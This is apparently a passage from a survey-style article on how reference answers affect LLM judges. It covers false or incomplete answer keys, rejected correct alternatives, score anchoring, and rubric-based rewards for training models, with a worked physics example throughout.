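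Comparing numbers helps less when a correct answer can take several values or forms. The judges wrongly rejected estimates that depend on reasonable assumptions, such as the number of books that would fit in a library. They also rejected sound explanations that were worded unexpectedly, and numbers that differed only by rounding. For example, one question asked how many yards longer a 100-metre pitch is than a 100-yard one. The official solution was 9.4, and all five judges gave zero to 9.361.

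A wider tolerance would accept that answer, which is within 0.5% of the solution, but it would also accept some wrong ones. In one of the two cases where the judges still gave too much credit after seeing the solution, the answer was 5,882 newtons and the solution was 5,760, a difference of about 2%. The human markers gave it zero because its physics was wrong, so a grader can't tell from a small difference alone whether it came from rounding or from an error.

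The researchers then tested how much the judges relied on the solution by altering it. A model moved a decimal point, flipped a sign, doubled the main number or made a similar change, and the judges marked the same answers again. Their average errors rose to between 0.216 and 0.384, well above their errors with no solution. On the 652 fully correct answers, they withheld 29% to 60% of the marks. For five multi-mark questions, every judge gave zero to an answer that deserved full marks.

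A judge that relied entirely on the false solution would have withheld nearly all the marks, so these judges relied on it only in part. They did so partly because the prompt asked for strict marking against the solution. They also gave marks without writing out their reasoning first. In a pilot with DeepSeek-V3.2, asking for step-by-step reasoning could reduce the error both with and without the solution, so the main results may overstate the problem for judges that reason before they mark.

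### When do the rejected alternatives outweigh the gains?

A reference can prevent many errors and still make a grader less accurate overall if enough correct answers differ from it. Consider an example with invented rates, in which 60 of 100 answers are correct. Without a reference, a grader passes 30% of the wrong answers and fails 10% of the correct ones. With a reference, it passes only 5% of the wrong answers. It fails 2% of the conventional correct answers, meaning those that resemble the reference, and 40% of the correct alternatives.

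| Condition | Wrong answers passed | Conventional answers failed | Alternatives failed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reference, 20 alternatives | 12 | 4 | 2 | 18 |
| Reference, 20 alternatives | 2 | 0.8 | 8 | 10.8 |
| No reference, 40 alternatives | 12 | 2 | 4 | 18 |
| Reference, 40 alternatives | 2 | 0.4 | 16 | 18.4 |

If a is the number of correct alternatives, the grader with the reference makes

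0.05 × 40 + 0.02 × (60 − a) + 0.4a = 3.2 + 0.38a

errors. This reaches 18 when a is about 39, so the reference reduces the total as long as fewer than 39 of the 60 correct answers are alternatives.

The reference starts to increase the number of correct answers rejected much earlier. Graders reject 6 without the reference, and more than 6 with it once there are 13 alternatives. With 20 alternatives, the reference cuts total errors by 40% but raises wrongful rejections from 6 to 8.8. A benchmark designer may welcome that trade-off, but it would be unwelcome to a student who used an unusual method.

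Whether the reference helps also depends on the measure. With 40 alternatives, the reference slightly increases total errors but raises balanced accuracy from 0.80 to 0.84. Balanced accuracy gives wrong answers as a group the same weight as correct ones, even though there are fewer of them, so the large gain on wrong answers counts for more.

The reference can also distort comparisons between systems. Suppose two systems each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, but 10 of the first system's correct answers differ from the reference, compared with 40 of the second's. The grader passes 66 answers from each system without the reference, but 57 from the first and 45.6 from the second with it. This gap of 11.4 points comes entirely from how often the systems' correct answers differ from the reference.

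### Telling the judge to credit alternatives

The simplest remedy is to tell the grader not to mark down correct answers that differ from the reference. Law exams need this instruction more than most, because courts and scholars often disagree about how to read a statute, and a student can defend either side. Two benchmarks of German law exams show the grader a model solution but word the instruction differently.

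The prompt in *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) uses the model solution as the benchmark but instructs the judge to award comparable points for defensible alternatives that fit the task and are soundly reasoned. A different result can earn full points for correctness. To avoid punishing one mistake twice, the judge must also assess the steps that follow an early error as if the earlier result had been right.

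In *GPBAM*, Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) prompt the judge to assess how well an answer agrees with the model solution. For full marks, the answer must cover every aspect of that solution in similar detail and reach the same outcome. It should also have a similar structure and justify any departure. The judge should ignore material that is not in the solution unless it is certain the material is legally correct and relevant.

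Both prompts allow alternative answers, but to different degrees. In a dispute over a statute, for example, the model solution might follow the courts while a student argues for the scholars' reading. Under the first prompt, the judge has to decide whether the student's argument is defensible, while under the second the judge has to be certain that it is correct, which is hard when lawyers disagree. Even then, the student cannot get full marks under the second prompt because the outcome differs from the model solution.

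Neither study shows how much difference this makes. Nagl and colleagues found that their judge's grades had a correlation with the average of three human reviewers of 0.76 on 30 solutions written by people and 0.64 on 15 written by models. They didn't report separate figures for solutions that differed from the reference, but they did exclude each task writer's grades from the human average because the writer knew the intended solution.

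Zubaer and colleagues checked their scale by submitting the model solutions, which scored 100 on all 81 cases, and solutions to other cases, which scored 0. A sound solution that differs from the model solution would fall somewhere in between, but nobody tested where. Across 32 models, essay scores correlated at 0.94 with the overlap between the statutes a model cited and those in the model solution. Models that are better at law probably do find more of the relevant statutes, but the same correlation would appear if the judges were rewarding resemblance. A direct test would take solutions that experts consider sound but different, and have one judge mark them with each prompt.

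The physics study is a reason not to rely on the instruction alone. Yeadon and colleagues instructed the judges to credit correct alternative methods, but the judges still withheld as many marks from correct answers as they did without the solution. They might have withheld more without the instruction, but the study didn't test that. The instruction also covered only methods. Several of the rejected answers differed in rounding, assumptions or phrasing, so the prompt should have mentioned those as well.

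An instruction to be generous can also make the judge pass more wrong answers, because it has to decide by itself whether an unfamiliar answer is right. In the invented example, suppose that the instruction halves the failure rate for alternatives to 20% but doubles the pass rate for wrong answers to 10%. Total errors would fall from 10.8 to 8.8 with 20 alternatives and from 18.4 to 12.4 with 40. With fewer than 10 alternatives, total errors would rise.

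### Several references

Another remedy is to supply more than one acceptable answer. This works best when there are few enough to list, though even then the lists tend to have gaps. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the knowledge of English and Kiswahili needed to teach children to read. Its judges had to accept differences in capital letters, hyphens and spacing but never a synonym, so a correct word missing from the list counted as wrong.

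During development, the researchers noticed that many models gave the same valid synonym, which was missing from the list of accepted answers. A native Kiswahili speaker later reviewed 138 questions and edited ten, mainly to add correct answers that the question-writing model had missed. The three judges all agreed on 97% of the short Kiswahili answers, but their agreement would not have exposed these gaps because they worked from the same list. An unlisted answer that many models give is a better sign of a gap, and a person can then check it.

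For worked solutions and longer texts, the number of references matters less than how different they are. Suppose that correct answers to a question use four methods, in shares of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%. If we collect k references at random from correct answers, the share of answers whose method appears in none of them is the sum, over all methods, of

p × (1 − p)ᵏ

where p is the method's share. That comes to 57% with one reference, 26% with three and 8% with ten. Random references keep repeating the common methods. Three references chosen to show the three most common methods would leave out only 5%.

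This helps explain why Freitag and colleagues found no gain from a second standard translation but did find one from a paraphrase written to be different. Thakur and colleagues found order effects, so when a prompt contains several references, some judgments are also worth repeating with the references in a different order.

An essay question has too many good answers to list. Yeadon and colleagues gave their judges five marked sets of physics essays, ranging from weak to excellent. These examples reduced the gap between the judges' mean mark and the human average from 13.4 points out of 100 to 3.2. But the judges ranked the essays no better than before, and their ranking had a correlation of 0.03 with the human ranking. The examples apparently taught them which marks to expect. The study can't show whether examples would help judges recognise a good essay, because the human markers hardly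 agreed on which essays were good. The average correlation between them was 0.05.

### A reference written for each answer

*RevisEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposed making a new reference for every answer. A language model improves the answer under review, and the judge uses the revised version as the reference. Poor answers should need a lot of revision, but a good one should need little, so it will closely resemble its reference whatever method or wording it uses. The paper reports that this worked better than judging with no reference or with an ordinary one, both on standard text-generation tasks and on open-ended requests.

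For the ball question, the reviser would keep answer A's energy argument and perhaps tidy its wording, so the judge would have no reason to prefer an equation of motion. Answer B is harder because the reviser may overlook the missing factor of 2. If the reviser corrects it, the new reference ends in 20 m and exposes the error. Otherwise, the new reference repeats 40 m and seems to confirm the wrong answer.

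The writer of an ordinary reference never sees the answer being graded, so the answer can't influence the reference. A reviser lacks this protection. It is also limited by its own ability, as were the judges that wrote their own references in Krumdick and colleagues' test, and a model that can't solve a problem is unlikely to revise a wrong solution correctly. Revision therefore seems better suited to open-ended writing, where the main risk is rejecting good alternatives, than to hard calculations, where it is accepting a wrong result.

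The two kinds of reference could work together. A reviser given the trusted result, 20 m, could correct B without changing A's method. It might still leave C unchanged, because C already ends in 20 m.

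## When does trusting the reference cause wrong grades?

Answer C to the ball question multiplies 20 m/s by 1 s and gets 20 m, which is right only because two mistakes cancel. A reference that gives the height as 20 m is correct, but it can't show a grader that C's argument is wrong. Trusting the reference can also cause wrong grades when the reference contains a mistake, or when it comes with a score that biases the grader's other scores towards it.

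### A correct result can hide faulty reasoning

Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 physics solutions for *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, including some like C. Three models wrote them in numbered steps for 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions meant to be hard for the best models. Physicists checked 174 of the solutions. Two models, one of which had written a third of the solutions, debated all 237. The lead researcher then settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed each label. The final labels were 130 sound solutions, 83 with a wrong final answer, and 24 with a correct final answer but a false step.

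Eight judges looked for the first false step in each solution. In the baseline condition, they had no reference. In two others, they saw the correct final answer, either with a warning that nobody had verified it or with an assurance that it was correct and a reminder that a correct result doesn't prove the reasoning sound. In the revision condition, each judge saw its own earlier verdict, made without the reference, then received the correct answer and could revise the verdict. In another condition, the judges had no reference and saw the solution one step at a time, ruling on each step before seeing the next.

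| What the judge had | Balanced accuracy | Faulty solutions with the false step located |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time, no reference | 0.614 | 20% |
| Whole solution, no reference | 0.637 | 26% |
| Whole solution, unverified reference | 0.712 | 29% |
| Whole solution, certified reference | 0.796 | 38% |
| Own earlier verdict, then certified reference | 0.783 | 42% |

The certified answer made the judges much better at telling faulty solutions from sound ones, but it helped them less in finding the first error. With the answer, they named a step after the first error in 35% of faulty solutions, compared with 21% without it. This would happen if the judges started from the wrong result and worked backwards, although the study doesn't establish that they did.

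A judge could have beaten all these averages without reading any reasoning. If it compared only the final answers and flagged every mismatch, it would catch the 83 solutions with wrong answers, miss the other 24 faulty ones, and leave all 130 sound ones alone:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (83/107 + 130/130) = 0.888

Yeadon and colleagues separated faulty solutions with wrong final answers from those with correct ones. When the final answer was wrong, the certified reference raised the share of errors found by 29.9 percentage points, to roughly 95%. When it was correct, the share fell by 8.3 points, from about 52% to 44%. There were only 24 such solutions, and the 95% interval for the change runs from −19.6 to +3.0 points, so the reference may have done some harm or made no difference, but there is no evidence that it helped. All eight judges improved more on the solutions with wrong final answers.

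The judges had good reason to become less suspicious. Of all 237 solutions, 45% contained an error, but of the 154 with a correct final answer, only 16% did. A correct answer is therefore good evidence that the reasoning is sound, but knowing the answer is correct doesn't help a judge tell the 24 faulty solutions in that group from the 130 sound ones. Balanced accuracy within the group was 0.586 without the reference and 0.597 with it.

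Having the judges commit to a verdict before seeing the reference didn't solve the problem. Once they learned the correct answer, they flagged 93.8% of the wrong-answer solutions they had previously passed, but only 18.0% of the previously passed solutions that reached the correct answer despite an error. Models often change a verdict simply because someone asks again, so the researchers ran a control in which the judges reconsidered without the reference. Compared with this control, judges who saw the reference correctly withdrew 41 percentage points more of their complaints about sound solutions, but they also withdrew 19 points more of their correct complaints about solutions with a correct answer and a false step.

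Most of the 24 errors were less serious than C's. Eight were in reasoning that the model later dropped or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation slips that didn't affect the result. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their correct answer. In one, the question was whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The model answered "down" because the amplitude falls. Amplitude is the wrong quantity, but the mute's added mass happens to lower the frequency as well. C belongs with these two, and two cases are too few to show how often judges miss such errors.

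On the ball question, a judge without a reference might notice that C ignores how gravity slows the ball. If the judge then saw that C's answer matched the correct one, 20 m, it would have a reason to drop this valid complaint. If it hadn't noticed the error, the match would give it no reason to look again. A worked solution gives the judge more to compare, because it shows that the ball's speed is zero at the top, which contradicts C's constant 20 m/s. Yeadon and colleagues supplied only final answers, so their experiment doesn't show how much a worked solution would help.

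A worked solution doesn't guarantee careful marking. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models a reference solution and a step-by-step rubric for each of 14 school mathematics problems. The models marked 224 answers by real pupils, and their marks differed from an expert's by two or more on 26% to 49% of them. A second person marked 50 of the answers, and none of those marks differed from the expert's by that much. The researchers examined Gemini 3 Pro's 64 large errors. In 26, the disagreement was about how serious a mistake was, and the model often gave partial credit for logic that wasn't there. In another 20, it was too lenient about gaps in the argument. The models always had the reference, so the study can't show whether it made them more or less lenient.

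People also find it hard to weigh a right result against wrong reasoning. Marshman, Maries and colleagues (2016), in *From Instructional Goals to Grading Practices*, had 43 physics teaching assistants mark two solutions to a problem about whirling a stone on a string. Both reached the correct force, 1292 N. One explained its reasoning, which revealed two mistakes that cancelled. The other gave only three lines of unexplained work, which also appeared in the first solution, so the second writer may have made the same mistakes. As quiz answers, the explained solution averaged 7.1 out of 10 and the unexplained one 8.3. As homework, they averaged 6.7 and 7.1, a gap small enough to be chance. C might likewise score higher if its writer left out the assumption of constant speed, because a marker would have less to object to.

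### When the answer key is wrong

Yeadon and colleagues also tested seven of the eight judges with false reference answers. They left each solution unchanged and replaced only the answer that the prompt described as known to be correct.

For 82 faulty solutions, the researchers presented the solution's own wrong answer to judges as the correct reference. The share of solutions that judges flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than with the true reference and 38.9 points lower than with no reference. In 177 cases, a judge working without a reference had identified the exact step that was wrong. Given the false reference, judges still passed the solution in 98 of these cases, compared with 2 when given the true reference.

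For 50 sound solutions, the researchers certified as correct a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The share of these solutions that judges flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 165 of the 199 cases where judges newly flagged a sound solution, they blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning instead of the conclusion. A person reading such a verdict would see a complaint about a specific step, with no sign that a faulty answer key had caused it.

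More capable judges were no less likely to be misled by a false reference. Without a reference, Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 84% of the faulty solutions and Fable 5 flagged 83%. When the false reference agreed with the solution, they flagged 27% and 19%. Wrong references also led Krumdick and colleagues' judges to reject correct answers, and false solutions had the same effect in the earlier physics marking study.

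Faulty answer keys are common enough to matter. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and judged 16 of the reference answers to be incorrect or physically defective. They corrected the keys before running their experiment and also dropped questions with more than one defensible answer. One of these, about metal fatigue, required a value for the maximum number of loading cycles. The key was based on ten million, but one million is equally standard, so a model that used it would lose the mark despite sound reasoning.

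*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger audit, in which experts checked all 2,500 items with help from language models. They accepted 668 without changes, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. An item could also need revision for an unclear question or a flawed explanation, so these counts don't mean that most keys were wrong. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised collection, and 30 to 40 points higher on items where the question or the key had been wrong. Some of that gain may come from the method, since the researchers used disagreement between models and the key to find suspect items. Experts made the final decisions, which limits this risk.

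Comparing keys with models' answers is still an easy way to find wrong keys. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, reviewed every multiple-choice question on which at most one model's answer matched the key. It found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school exam. According to one of them, a study design supported neither type of inference, but it did support inference to the population. The method can't catch a mistake that the models share with the key. This would happen if the models had memorised a wrong key, and a judge would then see an answer and a reference that agree, as in the experiment with the 82 faulty solutions.

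A reference can also be incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined short answers to factual questions, using references that sometimes omitted correct answers. In 624 judgments based on these references, judges accepted 5 wrong answers and rejected 66 correct ones, mostly because of the omissions. For 26 answers that the reference-based labels counted as wrong but human annotators considered correct, judges who had only the references gave mean scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges who had retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78. On questions like these, an answer that matches the reference is nearly always correct, but a mismatch needs a second check. Even a match is little evidence that the reasoning behind the answer is correct.

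### When does a judge overrule the reference?

Judges don't always follow the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee and colleagues tested thirteen judges on four collections of factual questions. Each question had its original reference, a false replacement, and a full-sentence answer matching each. For example, one question asks who played the Elephant Man in the film. The original reference is John Hurt, and the replacement is Dwayne Johnson. The researchers counted a verdict as right if it agreed with the reference the judge was given. With Johnson as the reference, a judge should accept the answer that names Johnson and reject the one that names Hurt.

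A random replacement was another answer of the same type from the same collection, such as one person's name for another's. A plausible replacement was a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5. Of the several kinds of replacement, random ones caused the largest errors. On a collection of science questions, they lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%, while plausible ones lowered it from 99.1% to 77.1%.

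Lee and colleagues conclude that judges rely too much on their own knowledge, but their detailed results are more complicated. The table covers the science questions with random replacements, and its middle column is calculated from the reported accuracy. A judge that always followed the false reference would accept all of the false answers and none of the true ones, while a judge that relied only on its own (correct) knowledge would do the opposite.

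| Judge | Accepted the true answer | Accepted the false answer that matched the reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 14.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 76.9% | 47.1% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 76.0% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5 | 8.2% | 98.8% |

GPT-4o rejected nearly every answer. It seems to have accepted an answer only if both the reference and its own knowledge supported it. The small reasoning model usually accepted an answer if either supported it. GPT-5 followed the reference closely, and its accuracy fell by no more than 2.8 points in any of the four collections. Only Qwen-2.5-72B tended to favour its own knowledge over the reference, but it still accepted nearly half of the false answers.

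Whether GPT-4o's behaviour is a fault depends on why the reference differs from what the judge learned in training. The judge should follow the reference if the fact has changed since then, but not if someone typed the wrong name into the answer key. In the second case, GPT-4o avoids rewarding most of the answers that repeat the mistake, but it also rejects most of the correct ones.

How strongly a judge believes its own answer seems to affect whether it defers to the reference. When the replacement was the judge's own wrong answer to the question, accuracy was almost the same as with the original reference. Judges resisted more when the replacement was a famous person than when it was an obscure one. They also resisted more on facts that never change than on facts that change quickly, about which they probably had weaker beliefs. They resisted plausible replacements less than random ones.

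These findings help explain why the physics judges accepted false references so readily. A judge that has learned who played the Elephant Man can confidently reject a false reference, but it may have little confidence in its own solution to a very hard physics problem. The false physics answers were also plausible, since leading models had produced them while trying to solve the question. The instructions differed too, because Yeadon and colleagues told the judges that the answer was known to be correct. They didn't test false answers with the warning that nobody had verified them, so we can't tell whether that warning would have led the judges to accept fewer of them.

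Instructions do have some effect. When Lee and colleagues told GPT-4o to base its verdict solely on the reference, the drop caused by random replacements in one collection shrank from 37.3 points to 22.5. On the science questions, asking it to reason step by step reduced the drop caused by plausible replacements from 22.0 points to 17.8, but increased the drop caused by random ones from 48.7 to 66.2. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them the judge had explicitly used its own knowledge to overrule the reference. In one case, the judge wrote that the answer matched the reference, then rejected it because Mowgli's main enemy is Shere Khan.

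Judges can also respond differently to a wrong reference on the same task. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tests whether judges can tell if a model has used software tools correctly. In one experiment, researchers swapped the reference for one from a different task with the same structure. QwQ-32B's results returned to what they had been without a reference, which suggests that it detected the mismatch and ignored the reference. Gemini-2.5-Pro's results stayed within 1.8 points of those with the proper reference. The paper describes this as anchoring to any reference, whatever it contains. But if Gemini had relied on the reference's content, a wrong reference should have made its results worse, so the presence of a reference alone may have changed how it judged.

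A simple calculation shows when a judge ought to defer. Let r be the probability that the reference is correct and q the probability that the judge's own answer is correct. Suppose that the two disagree, that one of them is right, and that their errors are independent. Then

odds that the reference is right = r(1 − q) / [q(1 − r)]

The odds are even when r equals q, so the judge should trust whichever source is more reliable on that kind of question. If 84% of the keys are sound, as in the physics review, a judge that is right 65% of the time should defer, because the odds favour the reference by 2.8 to 1. A judge that is right 90% of the time should trust its own answer, which the odds favour by 1.7 to 1. But if the prompt says the reference is certainly correct, r is 1 and deferring is always reasonable. Developers who use that wording for an unchecked key give the judge false information.

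Newer judges may make this problem worse. GPT-5 followed false references much more reliably than GPT-4o, as Lee and colleagues wanted, and the strongest physics judges were among those most misled by a false answer. The better a judge follows instructions, the more its grades may depend on the reference being right. Using the judge's own answer as the reference does not reliably prevent this, because that answer can also be wrong. As in Krumdick and colleagues' test, the judges in *Do Before You Judge* (2025) benefited from using their own answers as references only on questions they had answered correctly.

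### Does a reference with a score pull other scores towards it?

Many prompts present the reference as an answer that deserves 5 out of 5. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) tested whether the reference's assigned score affects the scores a judge gives to other answers. They had noticed the problem while grading a financial assistant, when adding one example of a 4-point answer changed the scores of unrelated answers.

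They used two collections with 4,781 responses in total, all with human scores and reference answers worth 5 points. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote further references meant to deserve 1, 2, 3 or 4 points. One model wrote each reference and the other checked that it fitted the description of that score. Five judges then scored the responses without a reference and with a reference at each level.

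Adding a 5-point reference changed between 35% and 49% of the scores, depending on the judge and the collection. GPT-4o changed about 46% of its scores in each collection, and those scores moved by an average of 1.2 points in one and 1.6 in the other. By comparison, reordering the rubric or replacing the numbers with letters or Roman numerals changed 16% to 25% of its scores.

A reference can change a judge's scores without making them worse. In one collection, the rank correlation between GPT-4o's scores and human scores was 0.567 without a reference and 0.605 with a 5-point reference. In the other, it was 0.553 without and 0.634 with. When GPT-4o had the reference, it scored each response three times and the researchers took the majority, so repetition may account for part of the gain. Across judges, 5-point references gave some of the highest correlations with human scores.

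With references worth 1 to 4 points, three of the judges, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen models, tended to give scores close to the reference's own. A judge that saw a 2-point reference gave more scores near 2, although the responses hadn't changed. The researchers recommend using only references that deserve full marks. These may work better because they show the judge what a complete answer looks like, so it can take marks off for what is missing. A 3-point reference doesn't show what would earn the other two points. The English examiners who received mid-band scripts had a similar difficulty and marked more strictly.

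The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reference's score, because a 2-point reference was also a worse text than a 5-point one. A judge may have responded to the poor content, the score or both. To separate them, researchers could show the same text with different scores. For the ball question, they could present answer B, which is missing a factor of 2, as worth 2 out of 5 in one prompt and 4 out of 5 in another. A judge might reasonably give C different marks in the two prompts, because a 2 for B implies stricter marking than a 4. But answer A is correct and complete, so it deserves 5 under either standard. If A scores lower when B is worth only 2, the score attached to B is biasing the judge.

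## How are reference answers turned into rubric rewards?

A judge that works from a rubric never sees the reference, so it can't copy the reference's score or favour its layout. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues used such a judge's scores to train a model.

### From reference to reward

The method has four steps:

1. A strong model, OpenAI's o3-mini or GPT-4o, reads a question and its reference answer and writes a rubric. It labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake).
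2. The model in training writes 16 answers to the question.
3. A judge, GPT-4o-mini, scores each answer using the question and the rubric.
4. A training algorithm called GRPO compares the 16 scores. It makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely in future and the others less likely.

The prompt for writing rubrics describes the reference as ideal but not exhaustive. It also requires criteria that a non-expert could apply without looking anything up, so the rubric writer has to put the necessary facts into the criteria. The judge gets information from the reference this way, even though it never reads the reference itself.

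Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. For the explicit reward, the judge decides separately whether the answer meets each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts:

explicit reward = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all the weights

Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.8. An answer meets a pitfall criterion by avoiding the mistake it describes. For the implicit reward, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescale to between 0 and 1. This leaves the weighting of the criteria to the judge.

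One published rubric concerns a patient with severe acidosis who needs sodium bicarbonate. The reference answer multiplies the patient's base deficit by body weight and by 0.3 to get 780 mEq, then recommends giving only about 150 mEq in the first four hours. The rubric classes both the 150 mEq dose and the formula as essential, and the steps leading to 780 as important. An answer that recommends the right dose for good reasons but estimates the deficit in another way would lose 1.7 of the 5.2 available points under the standard weights and score 0.67.

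Another reference answer is only that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene, but the model wrote a rubric with seven criteria. One requires an explanation of "immulcifiers", a word from the question that is probably a mistake for "emulsifiers". Most of this rubric must have come from the question and the model's own knowledge, so a rubric can contain errors that are not in the reference.

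### How much did the rubrics add?

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, separately on about 20,000 medical questions and about 20,000 science questions. They tested the medical models on 1,000 questions from HealthBench, which scores answers by criteria that clinicians wrote, and the science models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. For the baseline, Reference-Likert, they trained on scores the judge gave by comparing each answer directly with the reference. The table gives results in percent from the July 2025 version of the paper. Where a cell has two figures, o3-mini wrote the rubrics for the first and GPT-4o for the second.

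| Reward in training | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 8.18 | 30.30 |
| Overall score, no reference or rubric | 24.89 | 34.09 |
| Reference-Likert | 31.55 | 37.75 |
| Explicit rubric reward | 25.59 / 29.79 | 33.33 / 30.30 |
| Implicit rubric reward | 31.07 / 31.94 | 38.64 / 36.62 |

The paper's abstract reports a relative improvement of up to 28% on HealthBench, which compares the best rubric reward with a judge that had neither a reference nor a rubric. The best rubric reward gained only 0.39 points over Reference-Likert on HealthBench and 0.89 on GPQA-Diamond, where repeated runs of the same model had a standard deviation of about 4 points. The explicit reward did worse than Reference-Likert on both tests. In this experiment, most of the benefit seems to have come from the information in the reference, and converting it into a rubric added little.

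The wording of the pitfall criteria may have hurt the explicit reward. According to the paper, these criteria describe avoiding a mistake, so meeting one should add to the score. But the prompt specifies descriptions that begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", which describe the mistake itself. If a judge marks such a criterion as met and the formula adds its weight, the answer gains credit for making the mistake.

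Gunjal and colleagues also say that rubrics reduce the stylistic bias of direct comparison. This is plausible, but neither test measures it. HealthBench may favour models trained with rubrics, because it also scores answers with checklists.

### Rubrics written with and without a reference

In a second experiment, the researchers trained the same model on HealthBench questions outside the test set. They had o3-mini write one set of rubrics using the reference answers and another without them.

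| What the training used | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers to imitate | 20.4% |
| Overall score, no reference or rubric | 23.9% |
| Reference-Likert | 31.7% |
| Rubrics written without references | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written with references | 35.9% |
| Rubrics written by people | 34.8% |

Rubrics made more difference here. Those written without references did about as well as direct comparison with the reference, and writing them with references added another 3.9 points. Rubrics written with references also did about as well as those written by people. The 1.1-point gap between them is probably noise, because what appears to be the same set-up scores 35.9% in one of the paper's tables and 37.2% in another.

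A stronger model writing the rubrics can partly make up for a missing reference. Without references, rubrics written by GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2%, while those written by five other models led to scores between 31.1% and 32.7%. The importance labels had a small effect. With the implicit reward, the model scored 38.8% without labels and 37.2% with them, but 34.9% when the rubric contained only essential criteria.

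The researchers also tested whether the rubrics helped judges. They took 3,027 ideal answers to health questions and had a model make a worse version of each, for example by removing a safety warning. Judges rated the better answer higher more often with a rubric than without one, and more often still if the rubric's writer had seen a reference. The test suits reference-based rubrics unusually well because the worse answer is a damaged copy of the ideal one, and a rubric based on the ideal answer is likely to list whatever is missing. None of the pairs contained a good answer that took a different approach, so the test couldn't reveal solution fixation.

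### Before and after Rubrics as Rewards

Prometheus, a judge model from 2023, was given both a rubric and a reference answer. Kim and colleagues also trained smaller versions without one or the other. On unfamiliar rubrics, the correlation between the judge's scores and GPT-4's fell from 0.847 to 0.745 without the rubric, and to 0.626 without the reference. On Vicuna Bench, a separate set of questions, it fell from 0.457 to 0.355 without the rubric, and to 0.349 without the reference. The reference therefore mattered much more than the rubric on the first test, and about as much on Vicuna Bench. GPT-4 had written both the references and the graded responses in the first test, so resemblance to the reference may have predicted its scores unusually well.

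These rubrics were also much more general than the later ones. Each covered about 20 instructions and described five levels of one quality, such as suitability for children. The judge used the rubric to know what to look for and the reference for the specific content. Gunjal and colleagues moved that content into the rubric.

They wanted to train models on tasks that a program can't check. A month later, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) also turned to rubrics for this reason in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*. Researchers have since changed where the criteria come from and what the judge sees. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues give the judge supporting material that the model in training never sees.

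In *QUBRIC* (2026), the rubric writer compares a stronger model's answer with a weaker one from the model in training. Anything the stronger answer does well and the weaker one lacks becomes a critical criterion, so the stronger answer acts as a reference. This focuses the rubric on what the model still has to learn, but it can turn a harmless difference into a requirement. If the stronger model uses v² = u² − 2gh and the weaker one makes an arithmetic error while using energy conservation, the writer may treat the equation as critical.

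### A rubric for the ball question

Suppose that a model reads the worked solution to the ball question and writes three criteria: "obtains 20 m" (weight 1.0), "uses v² = u² − 2gh" (0.7) and "gives the unit" (0.3). The weights add up to 2.0. Answer A, which uses energy conservation, meets the criteria for the result and the unit:

A's reward = (1.0 + 0.3) / 2.0 = 0.65

Answer B gets 40 m because it drops the factor of 2 from the equation. If the judge overlooks this and gives it credit for the equation,

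B's reward = (0.7 + 0.3) / 2.0 = 0.5

The table shows what happens if we replace the equation with "gives a valid derivation", at the same weight.

| Answer | Rubric requires the reference's equation | Rubric requires a valid derivation |
|---|---|---|
| A: energy conservation, 20 m | 0.65 | 1.0 |
| B: reference's layout, 40 m | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| C: assumes constant speed, 20 m | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| D: long and correct, 20 m | 1.0 | 1.0 |

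When the rubric requires the equation, a wrong answer scores almost as high as a completely correct one, and C's faulty argument ties with A's sound one. No choice of weights could give A and C different scores, because they meet the same criteria. If GRPO compared only these four answers, the average reward would be 0.70 with either rubric. A scores above that average with the other rubric but below it when the rubric requires the equation, so training with the equation requirement would make A's method less common.

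A criterion that requires a valid derivation makes the judge decide what is valid, and a judge that misses C's error would give C 1.0. For this reason, the *QUBRIC* prompt forbids such abstract criteria and tells the writer to include every detail the judge will need. A writer following this instruction might choose "obtains h = u²/2g", which A and D do and B and C don't. But a pupil could also correctly multiply the average speed of 10 m/s by the 2 s that the ball takes to rise, without ever producing that formula. Describing the working more precisely reduces how much physics the judge needs to know, but it may also exclude more correct answers.

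A penalty can separate A from C without requiring a method. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) subtracts the weight of each mistake the judge finds, then divides by the total of the positive weights only. If the original rubric also takes off 0.7 for assuming constant speed, C's score drops to (1.3 − 0.7)/2.0 = 0.30 while A keeps its 0.65. But the rubric's writer has to anticipate the mistake, and Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are poor at this.

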